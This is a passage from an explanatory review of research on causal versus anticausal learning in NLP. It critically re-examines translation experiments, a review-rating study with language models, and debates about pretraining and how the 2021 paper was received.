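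For a related reason, Jin and colleagues left out studies on adapting translation systems to words missing from the training data. The mechanism might differ for those words. Excluding these studies keeps the survey closer to the theory, but unfamiliar words are a common problem when a translation system moves to a new domain, so the results are a weaker guide to domain adaptation as developers practise it.

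### Recommendations and limits

The paper's main practical advice is to record causal direction when collecting data. Researchers can collect examples in only one direction and document it, or mix directions and label each example. Jin and colleagues gave SciTLDR, a dataset of scientific papers with very short summaries, as an example. It should be causal, because people probably wrote the summaries after the papers or peer reviews they are based on. The advice is sound even if the survey's findings are unreliable, because causal direction is easy to record during collection and hard to recover later.

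Jin and colleagues also proposed adding a tag to each training input that marks whether the model is predicting a cause or an effect. Developers could then keep all the data without treating the two kinds alike. Another option is to choose semi-supervised learning methods by causal direction. In translation, for instance, developers would use self-training, which draws on extra text in the input language, only for anticausal data. They could use back-translation, in which a model translates extra text in the output language back into the input language to create new training pairs, for both causal and anticausal data.

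Jin and colleagues also suggested inferring how data was collected from the traces this leaves in the data. If nobody knows which of two variables came first, researchers could compare description lengths in both directions, or see which direction benefits more from SSL or DA. Because the two groups in the survey overlap, the gain from SSL on one dataset would be weak evidence of its direction. Inferring direction from a DA gain is even riskier, because the theory does not determine which direction should gain more.

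Besides selection bias, Jin and colleagues listed several limits. The principle of independent causal mechanisms is an idealization, and a hidden common cause of input and output would shrink the difference between causal and anticausal tasks. The survey also leaves out unsupervised domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning that uses extra outputs instead of extra inputs. The second omission matters because the outputs in causal learning are the effects, so their distribution can carry information about the mechanism. Schölkopf and colleagues had already described conditions under which extra outputs help. Even if extra inputs are useless for a causal task, other unlabelled text may still help.

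The analysis also treats each task as having a single input and a single output. Jin and colleagues left it to future work to use the order of words within a text and to handle inputs that contain both causes and effects of what the model predicts.

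## From 2022 to 2026: follow-up experiments and reception

Four of the 2021 paper's seven authors returned to translation a year later, working with Markus Freitag of Google Research. Ni and colleagues built a larger CausalMT corpus from European Parliament speeches, covering five language pairs with 92,000 to 248,000 sentence pairs for each direction of translation. They trained translation models on it and compared BLEU scores, which test practical importance more directly than description lengths do.

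They started from translationese, the features that distinguish translated text from text originally written in the same language. Translated text tends to be wordier and to use a smaller vocabulary. Researchers had worried that this distorts tests of translation systems, because a source text that is itself a translation may be easier to translate. Graham and Haddow (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, recommended leaving pairs with a translated source out of test sets.

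Ni and colleagues argued that the training data matter too. For a model that translates German into English, they distinguished three factors:

- **Test-model match:** whether the test pairs have German originals, so that people translated them in the same direction as the model.
- **Train-test match:** whether people translated the training pairs and the test pairs in the same direction.
- **Data-model match:** whether the training pairs have German originals (causal learning) or English ones (anticausal learning).

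Any two of these determine the third. A model trained on German originals may therefore do well on a German-original test either because its learning is causal or because the test resembles its training data. Ni and colleagues scored each model on both kinds of test to separate the two explanations.

### Matching the training data to the test

The match between training and test data had a large effect. These are the BLEU scores for German into English, with the total amount of training data held constant:

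| Training pairs with German originals | Test with German originals | Test with English originals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24.68 | 35.86 | 30.27 |
| 50% | 30.86 | 34.53 | 32.70 |
| 100% | 31.33 | 27.07 | 29.20 |

Switching all the training data to the test's direction raised the score by 6.7 points on one test and 8.8 on the other. The other tasks showed the same pattern. Ni and colleagues concluded that test pairs with translated inputs are not always easier, and recommended reporting both scores instead of dropping half the test.

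An even mixture of the two directions had a higher average than either direction alone in every task with usable figures. (The published table repeats the English–Spanish numbers for English–French, as totals elsewhere in the paper show.) This favours one of the two options that Jin and colleagues offered in 2021, mixing directions and labelling each pair. Labels had already proved useful. *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (2019) treats translated and original text as two languages, so that a tag can make the output resemble original writing. Ni and colleagues reported that human judges found the resulting translations more accurate and natural.

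### Causal against anticausal training

To isolate the effect of causal direction, Ni and colleagues made the two training corpora for each language pair more alike by matching each sentence in one with a sentence of similar length and content in the other. The matches are loose. For example, one pairs a call for a strong and democratic European Union with a call for a common energy policy. They then compared causal and anticausal models on both tests. They reported an advantage for causal training of up to 12.25 BLEU, but causal training did better in only six of the ten tasks.

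Of those ten effects, only the two for English–Spanish are differences between average scores on the two tests, which is how Ni and colleagues described all ten. The other eight are differences between summed scores, which makes them twice as large. For English into German, the causal model scored 21.88 and 28.77, and the anticausal model scored 25.33 and 22.19. The published effect is +3.13, but the difference between the averages is +1.57.

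The next table puts all ten on the scale of averages. Each row has the same two corpora, used for translation in both directions.

| Languages | Effect of causal training in each task | Better corpus | Mean of the two effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and German | Into German +1.57, into English −0.95 | English originals, both times | +0.31 |
| French and German | Into German +2.79, into French −1.79 | French originals, both times | +0.50 |
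| French and English | Into English +0.72, into French −0.07 | French originals, both times | +0.32 |
| French and Spanish | Into Spanish +2.92, into French −1.37 | French originals, both times | +0.78 |
| English and Spanish | Into English +12.25, into Spanish +3.50 | The causal one each time | +7.88 |

In four of the five language pairs, the same corpus produced the better model for both tasks. That corpus is causal for one task and anticausal for the other, so most of the difference must come from something else about it, such as the quality of the translations.

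Averaging the two effects in each row cancels a corpus's advantage if it is equally large in both tasks. The average is positive in all five rows, but in the first four it is only 0.3 to 0.8 BLEU, which could be due to random variation between training runs. Without the matching, the average for English and German is slightly negative.

The effect of 12.25 depends on one model. Before matching, the anticausal Spanish-to-English model scored 31.91 and 40.74, and the causal advantage was 0.3 points. After matching, that model scored 21.69 and 25.24, while the other three English–Spanish models lost at most about three points on either test. One of those three was trained on the same English originals and Spanish translations in the opposite direction, and it lost less than a point. A failed training run or an error is therefore a more likely explanation than causal direction.

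Ni and colleagues also tested semi-supervised learning by adding original text without translations. Under the theory, self-training on extra inputs should not help when the input is the cause, which here is the original text. But on news sentences, self-training added 1.9 to 2.6 BLEU when the input was the original and only 1.3 to 2.2 when it was a translation.

This test is confounded because the extra text was original writing and so resembled the first kind of input more closely. But the result conflicts with the 2021 paper's practical advice to use self-training only for anticausal data. Ni and colleagues instead recommended adding text in the original language of the test set, which means using self-training when the task is causal.

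### Which came first, the review or the rating?

The 2021 task table lists review sentiment as anticausal, but a reviewer may write the good and bad points first and then decide on a rating. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to tell the two cases apart in existing datasets, which do not record whether the review or the rating came first.

Lyu and colleagues used the peak-end rule, a finding from psychology that people tend to judge a past experience by its most intense moment and its end more than by its average. They associated this kind of quick judgement with reviewers who choose a rating first and then justify it, and a balanced average with reviewers who write first and rate afterwards.

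A program scored each sentence of a review from 1 (most negative) to 5 (most positive). Lyu and colleagues then calculated the average of all the scores and, separately, the average of the most extreme score and the last one. If the star rating was closer to the first average, they classed the review as text-first, and otherwise as rating-first. By this method, 56% of Yelp reviews, 54% of Amazon reviews and 39% of app reviews were text-first.

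One of their own examples shows how fragile the method is. A four-star review of a bar has sentence scores of 4.57, 4.67, 4.53, 4.20 and 1.60. The overall average is 3.91 and the peak-end average is 3.14, so the review counts as text-first. But in the last sentence the reviewer advises readers to ask for two dipping sauces because one is not enough, which is praise that the program wrongly scored as a complaint. If that sentence had scored 4.20, like the one before it, the two averages would have been almost identical.

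A more basic problem is that the peak-end rule describes how people remember experiences, not whether they write a review before choosing a rating. Lyu and colleagues had no reviews for which this order was known, so they could not check whether they had sorted them correctly. Their percentages are therefore not a reliable measure of how many reviews are causal, although the study gives good reason to doubt that all of them are anticausal.

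Lyu and colleagues next asked language models to predict the ratings of 1,000 Yelp reviews. One prompt described a customer who wrote the review and then chose a rating, and another described a customer who chose the rating first. The table gives the results for GPT-4 (2023) as F1 scores, which range from 0 to 100 and penalize both missed and false labels.

| Reviews | Standard prompt | Text-first prompt | Rating-first prompt |
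|---|---|---|---|
| Text-first | 58.62 | 54.23 | 58.58 |
| Rating-first | 62.57 | 72.52 | 76.80 |

On rating-first reviews, the matching prompt raised GPT-4's score by 14 points, but the mismatched prompt also raised it by 10. On text-first reviews, the matching prompt lowered the score. The rating-first prompt beat the text-first prompt by 4.3 points on both groups, so for GPT-4 the advantage came from the prompt itself and not from its match with the data. Among the older models, matching raised the scores of LLaMA and Alpaca by 10 to 19 points on both groups but lowered GPT-3's score by 16 points on text-first reviews.

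The two groups may also differ in difficulty, because Lyu and colleagues used the rating itself to sort the reviews. An average over many sentences usually falls near the middle of the scale, while the peak-end score is more extreme. One-star and five-star reviews are therefore more likely to count as rating-first, and they are probably easier to predict than three-star reviews.

### The challenge from pretraining

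Lyu and colleagues observed that the earlier evidence came from models trained from scratch on data with a single causal direction. A large language model learns from data with both directions and receives its task as a prompt. Pretraining poses a larger problem for the 2021 claim. Since about 2018, developers have usually trained language models to predict missing or upcoming words in large amounts of unlabelled text before training them on a particular task. This has improved tagging, parsing and summarization, which the 2021 table lists as causal, even though under the theory unlabelled inputs should not help with causal tasks.

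Defenders of the claim could reply that pretraining is not SSL in the paper's sense. Jin and colleagues defined SSL as using unlabelled inputs to learn more about P(X), whereas pretraining data can also include outputs. This reply is reasonable for summarization, because the web contains many summaries and the theory allows extra outputs to help in causal learning. It works less well for parsing, because ordinary text rarely contains parse trees. It is also hard to exclude pretraining from SSL when the 2021 survey included methods that train a model to predict the next word as a second task, and the cipher experiment used a model that learned to restore damaged text.

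A better defence is that the text and its labels share a hidden cause, since Jin and colleagues predicted that SSL would work for "anticausal (or confounded)" tasks. A linguist who tags a sentence knows the same grammar as the person who wrote it, so grammar influences both the text and the tags. Suppose the labelled sentences contain "cat" but not "ferret". Unlabelled text shows that the two words appear in similar places, so a model can infer that "ferret" is also a noun. Linguists define parts of speech partly by where words occur, whereas the annotator in the earlier example chose a private threshold unrelated to how the inputs were distributed.

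This defence makes the theory less useful. Writers, translators and annotators share a language and much of their knowledge of the world, so nearly every language task is confounded to some degree. Causal direction might still predict where unlabelled text helps more, but it could no longer identify tasks where such text is useless.

Pretraining may also help by giving similar sentences similar internal representations, so that a label for one sentence improves predictions for others. The main theoretical result since 2021, by Wu and colleagues, does not cover this case. They proved that unlabelled inputs do not help in causal learning under a model in which each distinct input has its own parameter. Under that model, the number of labelled examples needed grows with the number of distinct inputs. Most sentences are unique, so if whole sentences are the inputs, that number is far larger than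 any realistic labelled dataset, and a useful language model has to generalize from one sentence to another.

Wu and colleagues' result for anticausal learning requires the distribution of the inputs to be enough to determine the underlying parameters, which they called a strong requirement. Text may not meet it. Suppose the only input is whether a review contains the word "great". Unlabelled reviews can be used to estimate only one number, the share that contain the word. But the model has three unknown parameters: the share of reviews that are positive, the share of positive reviews that contain "great", and the share of negative reviews that do. No quantity of unlabelled reviews can determine all three. Richer inputs can make the problem solvable, but the causal direction alone does not guarantee it.

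Moore and colleagues extended causal SSL to inputs that include causes of the label, its effects, and other causes of those effects. Their method learns how the variables generate one another and then creates artificial labelled examples. It requires a known causal graph, but a sentence has no markings to show which parts are causes of its label and which are effects.

An experiment could separate causal direction from most of these complications. Researchers could collect reviews whose writers chose a rating before writing, then ask other people to read the same reviews and rate them. Only the origin of the labels would differ. If pretraining helped equally with both sets of ratings, causal direction would matter little in practice for this task.

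### Reception

Surveys presented the 2021 findings with few qualifications. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, described the 2012 survey of semi-supervised learning results and added that "similar results apply for natural language processing". They did not discuss pretraining there.

The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reprints the task table and the advice to record causal direction, but its summary of the evidence is inaccurate. It attributes differences in "self-supervised" learning and domain adaptation to splitting translation data by direction. Jin and colleagues studied semi-supervised, not self-supervised, learning, and split translation data only to measure description lengths.

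Jin made the paper a chapter of her doctoral thesis and kept its recommendations. Other researchers have mostly used its vocabulary and its classification of tasks. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, cited it for treating sentiment as anticausal. They took other causal terms from Veitch and colleagues, who also distinguished causal from anticausal text data in 2021. The labels remain disputed. Grunenwald and colleagues treated news topics as causal because an article's content determines its category, whereas von Kügelgen and colleagues had described identifying a document's topic as anticausal in 2019. Either may be right, since an editor can choose the topic before an article is written or a reader can assign it afterwards.

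Grunenwald and colleagues tested invariant risk minimization, a training method that favours patterns that predict the label equally well in several datasets. They added misleading cues to the training texts and reversed them in the test. The method beat ordinary training by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points in all nine comparisons, which covered both causal and anticausal tasks. But they kept the class proportions constant in the anticausal task, so the experiment excluded changes in P(Y), one of the main reasons anticausal models should transfer badly according to the 2012 theory.

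Research on translation has continued to find that the origin of training text matters. In *Lost in Literalism*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cited Ni and colleagues among earlier studies of translationese. They asked professional translators to examine samples of the translation data used to train large language models. The translators marked more than a fifth of the text as unnaturally literal in 34% of the German–English samples and 40% of the English–Chinese ones. Cleaning up or filtering such examples made the models' translations more natural. This result supports recording how people produced a text, but it does not depend on the principle of independent causal mechanisms.

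A search of preprints from 2024 to 2026 found further citations, including one in *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (2025), but no independent attempt to replicate or refute the 2021 experiments. Jin, Schölkopf and their co-author Mrinmaya Sachan worked on both direct follow-ups, one on translation and one on sentiment.
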